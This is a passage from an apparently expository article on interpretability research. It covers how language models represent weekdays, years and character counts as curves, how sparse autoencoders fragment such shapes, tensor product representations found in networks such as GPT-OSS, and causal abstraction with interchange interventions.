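For the two better models, Engels and colleagues intervened on the word "Monday". They fitted a circle to the five directions along which the activations varied most, moved the point for Monday to the position of another day, and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all questions. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a question about the other day. When they used the plane that the autoencoder had found instead, in Mistral's layer 8, the new answer scored 2.01 higher than the old one on average, compared with 2.58 for the fitted circle. But the fitted circle stopped working when they applied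 it two layers earlier, while the autoencoder's plane still put the new answer ahead by 2.32.

These interventions show that the circle carries the identity of the day, but not that the model adds days by turning round the circle, because a model that used the circle only as a label would respond in the same way. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found a different method in a closely related model, Llama-3.1-8B. To find the month six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later converts 14 into February. When the researchers transplanted the relevant part of the activation from a month question into a plain sum, the model output the number 14 (or, oddly, 114). Such transplants gave the expected number in over 60% of cases and never produced a month. The model had combined the inputs by layer 18, but the circle for the answer appeared only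 in layers 22 to 25.

The model does use circles for the addition itself, as the network for addition modulo 113 did, but with periods such as 2, 5 and 10 that suit decimal numbers. It does not do clock arithmetic with a twelve-month clock, although the circle of months and the successful interventions could suggest that it does. Feucht and colleagues studied only one model and only questions that count forwards, so other models may work differently.

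### Curves that bend

A circle is one example of a representation manifold, a smooth shape in activation space whose points stand for the values of one feature. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) defines a feature as a set of values with a distance between any two of them. For instance, years form a line and dates of the year form a loop. A faithful representation keeps neighbouring values next to each other, and may also preserve the distances between them.

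Their main theorem connects distance in the concept to distance along the curve. Suppose that all vectors have length 1, and that the cosine similarity of two nearby vectors (1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular) depends smoothly on the squared distance d² between the values they represent. Call this function g. For two vectors u and v of length 1,

‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2 × similarity.

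For small d, the similarity is about 1 + g′(0)d², where g′(0) is negative because similarity falls as distance grows. The vectors are therefore about √(−2g′(0)) × d apart. Adding up many small steps gives the theorem that the length of a path along the curve is a constant times the length of the corresponding path through the concept.

Modell and colleagues tested this on three features. In GPT-2, the years 1900 to 1999 lie along a curve in almost perfect order, but their spacing does not match the calendar. The spacing does match if each year is measured as log(2019 − year), with a correlation of 0.99 (GPT-2 came out in 2019). On this scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is nearly six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901. The researchers tried the logarithm only after the ordinary scale had failed, so the good fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be. In a separate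 OpenAI model that turns text into vectors, dates fitted a yearly loop well. Colours followed the order of the colour wheel, but the distances between them matched the wheel only weakly.

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) followed a curved representation through an entire computation in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, which Anthropic first published in October 2025. They studied how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in text of a fixed width. The model receives text as numbered chunks, so it has to compute how many characters each line contains. In one example, the current line has 42 characters and the limit is about 50. The word "tin" would fit, but "aluminum" is too long, so the model should start a new line before writing it.

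The researchers averaged the activations for each character count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages lie near a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variation. A straight line would need vectors of very different lengths to keep 150 positions far enough apart, and transformers handle such vectors poorly. One component of the model rotates the curve for the current count so that it lines up with a similar curve for the line's width when the count is slightly below the width. Several such components work at different offsets, since one alone could not distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17. In the last step, the model represents the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word in perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary is enough to separate "break the line" from "carry on".

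When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the count in the six dimensions with the average for a different count, the model's decision about the line break changed. Deleting the six dimensions had a large effect only where a line break was due. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* follows a similar curve through the training of a small network. Deleting the curve has no effect early in training, but does more damage as the curve takes shape.

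A dictionary method related to the sparse autoencoder represented the same curve with ten features. One was active for counts of roughly 35 to 55, another for 45 to 65. Usually two were active at once, and their relative strengths located the count. The ranges widened at higher counts, as they often do when people and animals estimate numbers. The ten features reconstruct the curve well, but people have no words for the places where they divide it. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* repeated the analysis in openly available models, where automatically written labels often left out the features' role in counting.

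### How a sparse autoencoder splits a circle

A simplified week shows why a sparse autoencoder breaks up a shape it could describe as a whole. The seven days lie on a circle of radius 1, with Monday at 0° and each following day 51.4° further round. The strengths in a sparse autoencoder usually cannot be negative, so two directions would cover only the wedge between them, but four (east, north, west and south) cover the whole circle. Tuesday is 0.62 × east + 0.78 × north, with a total strength of 1.4. The total averages 1.27 over the week, and every day except Monday needs two directions.

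A dictionary with a separate direction for each day reconstructs the week just as accurately. It uses only one direction at a time, with a total strength of 1, so it receives a lower activity penalty. Engels and colleagues argue more generally that an autoencoder that covers a circle with two directions must keep both active, so training tends to make it learn many directions instead.

The seven-item dictionary loses nothing in the copying, but its list of labels leaves out most of the circle's structure:

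- **Order.** Nothing in the labels shows that Tuesday follows Monday. The directions still contain this information, since neighbouring days have a similarity of 0.62 and days three apart have −0.90.
- **Operations.** On the circle, "two days later" is a single rotation. With separate features, it takes seven rules, one for each day, and adding any number of days takes 49.
- **Points in between.** The autoencoder writes the point halfway between Monday and Tuesday as 0.55 × Monday + 0.55 × Tuesday. A reader could take this for a text that mentions both days.
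- **Interventions.** Adding the Tuesday direction at full strength to Monday does not produce Tuesday. It produces a vector of length 1.80 that points halfway between the two.

Gurnee and colleagues describe the many pieces and interactions that result as a complexity tax on the interpretation.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish three outcomes. In capture, a small, fixed group of directions describes the whole shape, as the four compass directions do. In shattering, different items cover separate parts of the shape, as in the seven-item dictionary. In dilution, many items overlap, and no small group of them describes the whole shape. The researchers trained autoencoders of five designs on Llama-3.1-8B and found dilution. For the years of the twentieth century, most autoencoders had some items that responded to years ending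 in a particular digit and others that carried information about the decade.

This fragmentation may explain some of the method's known weaknesses. On a continuous circle, one set of evenly spaced directions is as good as another, so two autoencoders can learn different items from the same network without either being wrong. Modell and colleagues suggest that much "feature splitting", in which a larger dictionary divides one item into several narrower ones, has the same cause.

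Bhalla and colleagues then tried to identify which items belong to the same shape. Engels and colleagues had grouped items with similar directions, but two items can belong to the same shape and point in nearly opposite directions, as Monday and Thursday do in the example. Bhalla and colleagues looked instead at which items are active together. They used the Ising model from physics, which estimates how strongly each pair of items tends to be active together or to exclude each other, after accounting for how often each is active. Strong exclusion can also be a sign that items belong together, because when a shape is split into several items, they are active at different times.

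In a comparison using only three items each for colours, days and temperatures, this method clearly separated the three groups, while similarity of direction did not. Applied to a whole dictionary, the method recovered shapes for temperature, colour and political bias. It also found one the researchers had not looked for, which tracks how uncertain a scientific measurement is. But they consider recovering shapes after the fact unreliable, because an item that belongs to several shapes blurs the pattern. They see it as a workaround until there are tools that look for whole shapes from the start.

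### Whether anything lies between the days

The list of losses rests on the assumption that points between the days mean something. Engels and colleagues found some evidence for this in Mistral, where the phrase "very early on Monday" moved the activation slightly towards Sunday and "very late" moved it towards Tuesday. But Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested the idea on three models and concluded that the days are seven separate states arranged in a circle.

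The researchers moved an activation round the circle at a steady speed in an early layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The output barely changed near each day and changed quickly between days. Earlier work had found smooth changes, but only in experiments that moved the activation in a late layer. The researchers also measured how strongly small changes in the early layer affected a late one. This sensitivity was lowest at the seven days, and the regions of low sensitivity extended outwards like spokes. Other studies have found low sensitivity around activations that real text produces, so text probably seldom produces activations on the arcs between the spokes.

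They then looked for text that might fill the gaps between days. Neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart, but clock times shifted a day's position by at most 6.3°, and irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" caused similar shifts. Pushing an activation halfway to the next day changed the train time that the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large push in a direction outside the plane of the circle changed it by one to two hours. Uncertainty about the day didn't fill the gaps either. For sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", activations mostly stayed near the spoke of one day and moved towards the centre as the two days became equally likely. In ordinary web text, the days formed seven clusters once the researchers subtracted the effect of the preceding words.

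A dictionary of seven items therefore translates weekdays better than the smooth circle suggests. It still leaves out the order of the days, but the halfway point that it seemed to misdescribe may have no meaning. The sensitivity test is limited because part of the pattern comes from the output scores for the names of the days, and researchers do not yet know how reliably low sensitivity identifies natural activations. The experiments on time and uncertainty do not depend on this test. Weekdays are also discrete, so the result may not carry over to quantities that vary continuously.

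### Neurons as ready-made pieces

How a sparse autoencoder divides a representation into features depends partly on the autoencoder itself. If a network's neurons were already meaningful units, researchers could study them directly without an autoencoder, as Cammarata recommends. According to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata now explains a well-known neuron that responds to both cats and cars by a V shape they share. On this reading, the neuron has one function, which people had described incorrectly. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main function if positive and negative activations are counted separately.

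Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* makes two more points in favour of neurons. Neurons in different layers write to roughly the same set of directions, and researchers can still interpret how the model spreads a fact over many neurons. *Part 2*, by Shone and Dunlap (2026), tests whether neurons are useful in practice. They detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering a model's behaviour with neurons worked about as well as trained methods.

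Not everyone accepts the larger claim. The news report cites Chris Potts of Stanford University, who regards the essay as little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how leading models work. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) also report contrary evidence from image networks, where combinations of neurons were on average easier to interpret than single ones.

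The most direct check so far concerns sparsity, meaning how few neurons a model needs at each word. Tigges and colleagues kept only the strongest 7.8% of the neurons in the selected parts of one model, and its loss rose by 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), inneratom-ai measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to stay within the same rise in loss. Within each of four model families, the share of neurons needed fell with size, for example from 37.9% to 21.5% in Google's Gemma 3 family. But the number needed grew, and the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. A person explaining a single prediction would therefore have more neurons to read in a larger model. This doesn't contradict the finding that each neuron has a clear job.

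Individual neurons can also be easy to interpret when a model computes with a circle. Feucht and colleagues traced the addition in Llama-3.1-8B to 28 neurons in one layer, about 0.2% of the neurons there. Switching off these neurons reduced accuracy on plain sums from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the layer's other neurons reduced it only to 86%. The 28 neurons are easy to describe. For example, in questions about the time of day, one responds when the starting hour is a multiple of five and the number of hours added leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 5. But no single neuron gives the answer. The vectors from neurons with the same period add together, and the angle of the total encodes the sum. Even with a description of each of the 28 neurons, explaining why they produce the right number would still require the circle.

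### Concepts as regions of a space

People also divide continuous ranges into discrete concepts. The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors has proposed a theory of how they do it, and *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov et al., 2026) presents his theory as a forerunner of the geometric view of networks. In this theory, a concept is a region of a space whose dimensions are qualities such as hue and brightness, and things that are farther apart in the space are less alike. Gärdenfors holds that natural concepts occupy convex regions, so if two shades are both red, every shade between them is also red. Such regions arise when people remember a typical example of each concept and assign everything else to the concept with the nearest example.

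The seven-item dictionary divides its circle in the same way. At any point, the strongest item is the one whose direction is nearest, so each day gets a 51.4° arc centered on a typical example of that day. Bhalla and colleagues similarly saw different items dominate the regions around different days in real autoencoders.

Their items for the last digit of a year, by contrast, can look like unnatural concepts by Gärdenfors's standard, which requires a concept to occupy a convex region. An item that is active for 1903 and 1913 but not for 1908 does not occupy a convex region of the timeline, but it covers one short arc on a circle of the ten digits. A machine's category can therefore seem arbitrary because the person examining it has placed it in the wrong space.

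Different people can divide the same space in different places. Pierucci and colleagues note that Russian speakers have to choose between *goluboy* for lighter blue and *siniy* for darker blue, while English has one word for both. English speakers can still see the difference and describe it with an extra word, as in "light blue", so people can represent a distinction even when their language has no separate words for it.

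A difference in distances causes more trouble than a difference in vocabulary. Suppose the typical early year is 1900 and the typical late year is 1999, both for a person and for GPT-2. For the person, 1960 is closer to 1999, so it counts as late. On the logarithmic scale that fits GPT-2, 1960 is closer to 1900, so it counts as early. "Early" and "late" would therefore cover different years in the two cases, even though the order of the years and the typical examples are the same.

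Colour would be a good test of whether a network's own boundaries follow human words, because shades, unlike weekdays, blend into one another. Bhalla and colleagues found that a model's colour words changed smoothly as they moved its activations along the shape formed by its representations of colours. But weekdays also seemed smooth until Gupta and colleagues moved the activation in an early layer, and they have left colour for later work. Russian has separate words for light and dark blue, so if words shape the network's early layers, a model trained on Russian might have two regions of low sensitivity among the blues where a model trained on English has one.

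## Symbolic structure found inside language model vectors

A weekday or a colour is a single value, so one point on a curve can represent it. The meaning of a sentence also depends on how its parts are arranged, so a vector for "cats chase dogs" has to encode which animals do the chasing.

### The binding problem and the dispute of 1988

Adding the vectors for the words loses this information, as it did for Rotterdam and Brussels, because a sum is the same in any order. The vector sum is also the same for 4 − 7 and 7 − 4, and for "if P, then Q" and "if Q, then P". Cognitive scientists call the task of linking each element to its position the binding problem.

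A network could avoid the problem by learning a separate concept for every combination, such as "cats as subject" and "cats as object". But 20,000 nouns in 50 grammatical positions would need a million unrelated vectors, and nothing the network learned about cats as subjects would carry over to cats as objects.

People do carry such knowledge over, and Fodor and Pylyshyn based their 1988 argument in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* on this regularity. According to *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025), they held that it requires representations built from reusable parts and operations that respond to how the parts are arranged. McLaughlin (2009) points out in *Systematicity redux* that if a network has both only because it implements a symbolic system, it offers no alternative to the symbolic theory.

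### Tensor product representations

A way to put symbolic structures into vectors already existed. In 1987, Smolensky, in *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems*, had described the tensor product representation (TPR). It divides a structure into fillers, which are its elements, and roles, which are their positions. "Cats chase dogs" has the fillers "cats", "chase" and "dogs" in the roles of subject, verb and object. If fᵢ is the vector for a filler and rᵢ the vector for its role, the whole structure is

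Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ.

The symbol ⊗ stands for the tensor product, which multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the other. For vectors with two entries,

(a, b) ⊗ (c, d) = (ac, ad, bc, bd).

Let "cats" be (2, 1) and "dogs" (1, 4), and let the subject role be (1, 0) and the object role (1, 1). We can leave out the verb, which is the same in both sentences.

| | Cats chase dogs | Dogs chase cats |
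|---|---|---|
| Subject | (2, 1) ⊗ (1, 0) = (2, 0, 1, 0) | (1, 4) ⊗ (1, 0) = (1, 0, 4, 0) |
| Object | (1, 4) ⊗ (1, 1) = (1, 1, 4, 4) | (2, 1) ⊗ (1, 1) = (2, 2, 1, 1) |
| Sum | (3, 1, 5, 4) | (3, 2, 5, 1) |

The sums now differ, and the words can be recovered with simple arithmetic. Subtracting the second entry from the first and the fourth from the third gives the subject. For "cats chase dogs" the result is (3 − 1, 5 − 4) = (2, 1), which is "cats". The second and fourth entries give the object, (1, 4), which is "dogs". This step, called unbinding, uses only weighted sums, so a linear probe can do it. Unbinding is exact as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. Role vectors with two entries allow only two such roles, so including the verb would require a third entry in each role vector.

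The price is size, as *Learning to See Analogies* (2020) notes, because the products outnumber the entries of the original vectors. A network also has no reason to store the products in a tidy order. To compare the formula with a real network, researchers therefore add a linear transformation that can compress, stretch, rotate and shift the result:

W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b.

### The DISCOVER procedure

Smolensky proposed TPRs as a way to design networks, but in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990) he also raised the possibility that networks might learn them unaided. McCoy, Soulos and two colleagues, including Smolensky, tested this on small networks and large language models in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026).

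Their method, DISCOVER, reverses the usual direction of translation. A probe goes from activations to human terms, and may pick out a small part of what an activation contains. DISCOVER goes from human terms to activations and tries to rebuild them whole:

1. The researchers record the vector that a network computes for each input.
2. They write each input as a set of filler–role pairs and fit the formula above to the recorded vectors. The fitting adjusts the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b.
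3. They put the formula's vectors in place of the network's own, let the rest of the network run, and count how often its whole output is correct. They call this share the approximation accuracy.

*RNNs Implicitly Implement Tensor Product Representations* (2018) introduced the method and applied it to recurrent networks, which read their input one item at a time. Three of the later paper's four authors also worked on it.

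Researchers have to decide what the roles are. McCoy and colleagues compared five role schemes for lists of one to six letters. The schemes are shown here for the list Q M Z C.

| Role scheme | Q | M | Z | C | Roles in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | first | second | third | fourth | 6 |
| Right-to-left | fourth from last | third from last | second from last | last | 6 |
| Bidirectional (letters before, letters after) | (0, 3) | (1, 2) | (2, 1) | (3, 0) | 21 |
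| Wickelroles (the two neighbours) | start, M | Q, Z | M, C | Z, end | 729 |
| Bag of words | present | present | present | present | 1 |

The first test used ten recurrent networks that had learned to reverse lists perfectly. When the formula with bidirectional roles replaced the part of the network that reads the list, accuracy was at least 99.98% in all ten. Right-to-left roles did nearly as well, but left-to-right roles did poorly, which is consistent with a task where the last letter must come out first. The bag of words, which records no positions, also failed.

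McCoy and colleagues then trained four network designs to copy lists, reverse them, and interleave them by taking letters alternately from the start and the end. With bidirectional roles, average accuracy was lowest, at 97.3%, for a transformer that had to compress the whole list into one vector before reversing it. The other eleven combinations of design and task averaged above 99%.

By contrast, the bag of words worked reasonably well for networks that sorted letters into alphabetical order, a task where the order of the input doesn't matter. The fit was also looser, with even the best scheme reaching only 87.1% for the standard transformer. These networks may follow the formula only roughly, or use roles that nobody tried.

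### What the formula forbids

A good fit is informative only if the formula could have failed. McCoy and colleagues give an example of what it rules out. With left-to-right roles, it must satisfy

TPR(QMZ) − TPR(QS) + TPR(VS) = TPR(VMZ).

To see why, write Q₁ for the vector that represents Q in first position, and so on:

TPR(QMZ) = Q₁ + M₂ + Z₃ + b
TPR(QS) = Q₁ + S₂ + b
TPR(VS) = V₁ + S₂ + b

Subtracting the second line from the first removes Q₁ and b, and leaves M₂ + Z₃ − S₂. Adding the third line cancels S₂ and brings in V₁ and b. The result is V₁ + M₂ + Z₃ + b, which is TPR(VMZ). This rule holds for any choice of fillers, roles, W and b. With right-to-left roles it generally fails, because Q is third from last in QMZ but second from last in QS, so the two Q terms don't cancel. The two schemes therefore require different relations among the network's vectors.

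Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, checked a similar rule on the networks' own vectors. They used recurrent networks that copied or reversed lists of six numbers. Shortened to three numbers, one of their sums is

(2, 1, 7) − (3, 1, 0) + (3, 5, 0) = (2, 5, 7),

where each bracket stands for the network's vector for that list. It swaps a 1 for a 5 in second position, and because all the lists have the same length, it should hold whether positions count from the left or the right. The vector closest to the calculated one belonged to the predicted list in 99.2% of cases.

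The formula has little freedom. With 21 bidirectional roles and 26 letters, 546 letter–position pairs and b determine the vectors for all lists of up to six letters, about 321 million of them. More roles do not guarantee success, since the 729 Wickelroles did worse than the 21 bidirectional roles for every design and task in the main experiment.

### Full stops in seven language models

A language model computes a vector for every word at every layer, so it has no single vector for a sentence. McCoy and colleagues used the vectors at the full stop, the first position where the model has processed the whole sentence. They examined five layers in each of seven models, from GPT-2-XL to Google's Gemma-3-27b.

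They first trained a separate transformer to reconstruct the preceding text from the full stop's vector. It perfectly reconstructed sentences such as "The spy helped the poet". Its accuracy was usually above 85% for lists of three to five nouns, and above 50% for sentences with varied grammar, where a single wrong word counted as a failure.

The researchers then gave this transformer the formula's vectors. Its accuracy on the simple sentences was again perfect when the roles were subject, verb and object. On lists, bidirectional roles worked about as well as the real vectors. On varied sentences, bidirectional roles beat roles taken from grammar, even after the researchers retrained the transformer to produce a grammatical analysis. The full stop seems to store mainly word order.

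On the varied sentences, the formula's vectors often worked better than the real ones. The transformer reconstructed 71% of the sentences from the middle-layer vectors of GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, and 96% from the formula's versions of those vectors. McCoy and colleagues infer that the model's vectors contain a noisy form of the structure, which the formula cleans up. That is plausible, but it means approximation accuracy can make a network's vectors look more cleanly structured than they are. Zhang and McCoy measured the fit directly for simple sentences in three language models, and report only that the formula explained more than 60% of the variance in each.

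### Replacing what GPT-OSS reads

The full-stop experiments do not show that a language model uses this structure, because a newly trained network read the vectors. McCoy and colleagues therefore tested GPT-OSS-20b itself on tasks from arithmetic, logic, programming and grammar. They replaced its vectors at every layer for the part of the prompt that varied between questions, and let the model answer.

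In the most successful scheme, each word's vector encodes that word and all the words before it. The vector at "poet" in "The spy helped the poet" contains five filler-role pairs, one of which pairs the filler "spy" with the role "subject noun, as seen from the object noun". The researchers wrote a set of these roles for each task. In code, one role was "the second element of the list named y".

With these roles, GPT-OSS answered almost as well as it did from its own vectors. The largest drop was 2.36 percentage points, in arithmetic. With its own vectors, its accuracy was 76% on syllogisms, 94% on turning active sentences into passive ones, and above 96% on the other four tasks. Schemes in which each vector encoded only its own word did worse, so the model combines several pairs in one vector. But in the grammar tasks, roles that recorded only word order worked almost as well as grammatical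 roles.

### Moving an adjective from object to subject

If a vector is a sum of filler–role pairs, it should be possible to change one pair and leave the rest alone. *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks* (2019) introduced this kind of intervention. Take the sentence "The economists stopped the polite tourists". To make the economists polite, the researchers start from the model's own vector E and calculate

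E − W(f(polite) ⊗ r(object adjective)) + W(f(polite) ⊗ r(subject adjective)).

The vectors of later words also contain information about the adjective, so the edit has to change them too. If the edit works, GPT-OSS performs its task as though its input had been "The polite economists stopped the tourists". McCoy and colleagues tried 31 types of edit, each on 100 examples.

| Edit | Accuracy |
|---|---|
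| Replace a number in a calculation | 97.8% |
| Swap two numbers in a calculation | 97.8% |
| Move a letter from one list to another in a program | 95.0% |
| Move an adjective from object to subject | 98.0% |
| Move a relative clause from object to subject | 95.8% |
| Move a prepositional phrase from object to subject | 89.2% |
| Average of all 31 types | 90.3% |

Five of the six edits listed beat the average, so some of the unlisted edits must have done worse. When the researchers changed only the edited word's vector, replacing a filler still worked almost as well, but changing a role worked much less often. GPT-OSS apparently stores a word's identity mostly in that word's own vector and spreads information about its position across the vectors of the words that follow.

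These edits might only be moving words along the line, with no regard for grammar. To find out, McCoy and colleagues compared two changes:

- "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian" becomes "The dancer behind the tutor recognizes the popular librarian".
- "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian" becomes "The dancer recognizes the tutor behind the popular librarian".

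Both edits move "popular" from fifth to eighth place, but between different grammatical positions. If GPT-OSS represented position only by word order, the edit for one sentence should also work on the other. With prepositional phrases like these, mismatched edits succeeded at most 7% of the time and matched ones at least 94%. With relative clauses the gap was smaller, and mismatched edits succeeded up to 61% of the time. GPT-OSS's representation of position seems to combine grammar and word order, in proportions that depend on the construction.

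### Pairings that the formula has not met

Even when the formula fits well and edits succeed, the network may still use the unwieldy solution of a separate vector for every filler-role pair. The formula can imitate that solution if the filler and role vectors are large enough. McCoy and colleagues built a network that used random, unrelated vectors for the pairs, and DISCOVER fitted it well.

To distinguish the two possibilities, the researchers fitted the formula without certain pairings, such as C in third position, and then tested it on inputs that contained them. If the network binds fillers to roles by a general rule, fitting the formula to C in other positions and to other letters in third position should be enough to predict the missing pairing. If it doesn't, the best strategy is to put the known elements in place and guess the order of the rest, which succeeds once in n! attempts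 for n unseen pairings, or 50% of the time for two and under 1% for five. On the network with random vectors, the formula failed as expected.

It clearly beat guessing on nearly all the trained networks. The exceptions included the standard transformer trained to interleave letters, the first layers of some language models, and GPT-OSS with two unseen pairings.

| Task | Ordinary fitting | With a penalty on dimensions |
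|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 8% | 43% |
| Syllogisms | 79% | 94% |
| Predicting what a program returns | 93% | 100% |
| Active to passive | 100% | 100% |
| Past to present tense | 100% | 100% |
| Statement to question | 100% | 100% |

The penalty encourages the formula to use few dimensions for its fillers and roles, which makes it harder to learn a separate vector for every pair. It mattered even more for the full stops, where accuracy on examples with five unseen pairings rose from 0% to between 86% and 90% in three language models. The researchers chose the penalty's strength using the same pairings, so these figures may slightly overstate the method's accuracy, but results on separate test pairings showed the same overall pattern.

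Arithmetic is the weakest result in the study. Its 43% accuracy is below the 50% expected from guessing, and it was also the only task where results on the test pairings were not clearly better than guessing. The formula fitted GPT-OSS's arithmetic well and the edits worked, but the model could represent "7 as the first number" and "7 as the third number" as unrelated items. The evidence for a general rule is strong for programs and grammar.

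### Probes and dictionaries as partial views

If networks bind fillers to roles, that would explain why simpler tools work and what they miss. Unbinding is a weighted sum, so Zhang and McCoy could calculate linear probes from the fitted formula, and these largely matched trained probes. The calculated probes for subject and object share their filler vectors, which separately trained probes do not reveal. Zhang and McCoy also calculated a sparse autoencoder from the formula, with one dictionary item for each filler-role pair. "Actor as subject" and "actor as object" would then look unrelated to anyone reading the labels, as separate dictionary items for the weekdays do.

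In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) found similar structure in the network trained on Othello moves. Ordinary probes for the board use 192 separate directions, one for each of the three possible contents of each of the 64 squares. The researchers replaced them with a probe that has one vector per square, one per type of content, and a shared table that binds them. This probe had 57.5% as many adjustable numbers as the ordinary probes and still read the board with 99% accuracy. Interventions based on it changed the network's moves almost exactly as predicted.

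Part of that saving is automatic, because a choice among three options never needs more than two directions. The rest, fitting 64 squares into 52 dimensions, is informative but modest. The geometry is more persuasive, because the squares' vectors formed a curved surface on which the board's rows and columns were visible, although the probe was given no information about which squares were neighbours.

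### What the choice of roles can hide

In all the experiments by McCoy and colleagues, people chose the roles. For GPT-OSS, people also wrote the rules that assign each word its role, so the formula receives a finished analysis of every sentence or program. The researchers chose this deliberately, to learn how networks encode structure whose content was clear. But it restricts the method to material that people already know how to analyse. The inputs also all came from templates. The 2019 study on role learning let the analysing network form its own roles, but it examined only recurrent networks.

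A successful scheme may also be more detailed than the one the network uses. For example, if a network records only each letter's distance from the left, bidirectional roles will still fit it perfectly, because roles with the same distance from the left can share a vector, however many letters follow. McCoy and colleagues say that identifying the true scheme would require simplifying a successful one until nothing more could be removed, which they did not attempt. The method also cannot identify the form of binding, because the other well-known ways of encoding symbols in vectors are special cases of the same formula. The result therefore supports a family of translations more strongly than any single one.

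The method also describes vectors without explaining how a network computes them. Most networks have no built-in tensor product, so GPT-OSS must compute these vectors another way. Researchers could follow each step from input to answer for addition modulo 113. Here they can say what the vector at "poet" contains and change it, but they can't say which parts of the model put "spy" there or how later layers use it.

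### The dispute after these results

McCoy and colleagues place their findings between Fodor and Pylyshyn's view and the opposite view, that neural networks make symbols unnecessary in theories of thought. Smolensky defended a middle position in 1988, arguing that networks approximate symbolic systems without matching them exactly. Edits that work 90% of the time fit this position, as do noisy full-stop vectors that become more useful when the formula cleans them up. Some departures from exact symbols may be useful because much of language is irregular, but the study covered only tasks that a short program could solve.

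By the definitions used here, such vectors are algebraic and can also have propositional structure. They encode the claims in a prompt, which is separate from whether the model represents those claims as true.

Finding symbolic structure in a model's vectors is not enough to meet Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) tested a training method that some researchers thought had matched human systematicity. The resulting model did poorly on rules that differed even slightly from those in its training, and they conclude that nobody has met the challenge. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) distinguishes systematic behaviour from systematic representation, which the debate often conflates. McCoy and colleagues found systematic representation, but they acknowledge that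 systematic behaviour is often missing. In a 2020 experiment, networks trained on sentences with "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it appeared as an object.

A network may develop regular vectors only for combinations it has met in training. Similarly, a table of word vectors can be perfectly regular and still have no sensible entry for a word that was never in its data. The tests with unseen pairings do not rule this out, because the researchers withheld those pairings from the formula but not from the networks. Fodor and Pylyshyn asked why a mind that can think one of the two thoughts about cats and dogs must also be able to think the other. If regular vectors do depend on training in this way, a language model can represent both thoughts because its training text contained similar nouns in both positions, and nothing in its design guarantees that it can.

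## The proof that an unrestricted map can fit any algorithm to any network

Most of the translations so far used simple maps such as weighted sums and rotations, and DISCOVER allowed only sums of filler-role pairs. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under mild conditions, an unrestricted map can perfectly match a network to any algorithm for its task, no matter how the network actually gets its answers.

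### What it means for a network to implement an algorithm

Psychologists have long tested children and animals on a task called hierarchical equality. The subject sees two pairs of objects and judges whether both pairs show the same relation. The answer is "yes" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. One algorithm for this task checks each pair separately, stores the two results, and then compares them. Another checks only the first pair separately, stores that result, and does the rest in a single step. The two algorithms always give the same answers, so nobody can tell from the answers alone which one a network uses.

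Causal abstraction is a theory of what would settle the question. It says that a network implements an algorithm if a map connects the network's activations to the algorithm's variables in such a way that matching changes have matching effects. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write the requirement as

τ(Run(network after change i)) = Run(algorithm after change ω(i)).

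Here τ translates activations into values of variables, and ω translates a change to the network into a change to the algorithm.

They illustrate it with a small hand-built network for hierarchical equality. If the objects are the bits x₁ to x₄, the first four neurons compute

max(0, x₁ − x₂), max(0, x₂ − x₁), max(0, x₃ − x₄), max(0, x₄ − x₃).

The first two neurons are both 0 when the first pair matches, and otherwise one of them is 1. Together they encode the variable "the first pair matches", and the other two do the same for the second pair.

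Researchers test such a claim with an interchange intervention. They run the network on two inputs, copy part of the activation from one run (the source) into the other (the base), and let the base run finish. For the base input 1, 1, 0, 1, the four neurons hold (0, 0, 0, 1) and the answer is "no". For the source input 0, 1, 1, 1, they hold (0, 1, 0, 0). Copying the first two neurons into the base run gives (0, 1, 0, 1). The corresponding change in the algorithm sets "the first pair matches" to false. Now neither pair matches, so the algorithm answers "yes", and the network should too.

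Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such interventions after which the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts.

Geiger and colleagues report that a network trained on hierarchical equality did not keep the variables in separate neurons, but that rotating its activations revealed them. A method called distributed alignment search looks for a suitable transformation automatically:

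1. The researchers choose an algorithm and decide how many coordinates of the transformed activation each variable gets.
2. They transform the base and source activations with a reversible map φ, copy the variable's coordinates from source to base, transform the result back, and let the network finish.
3. They adjust φ until the network's answers agree with the algorithm's as often as possible. The network's own weights stay fixed.
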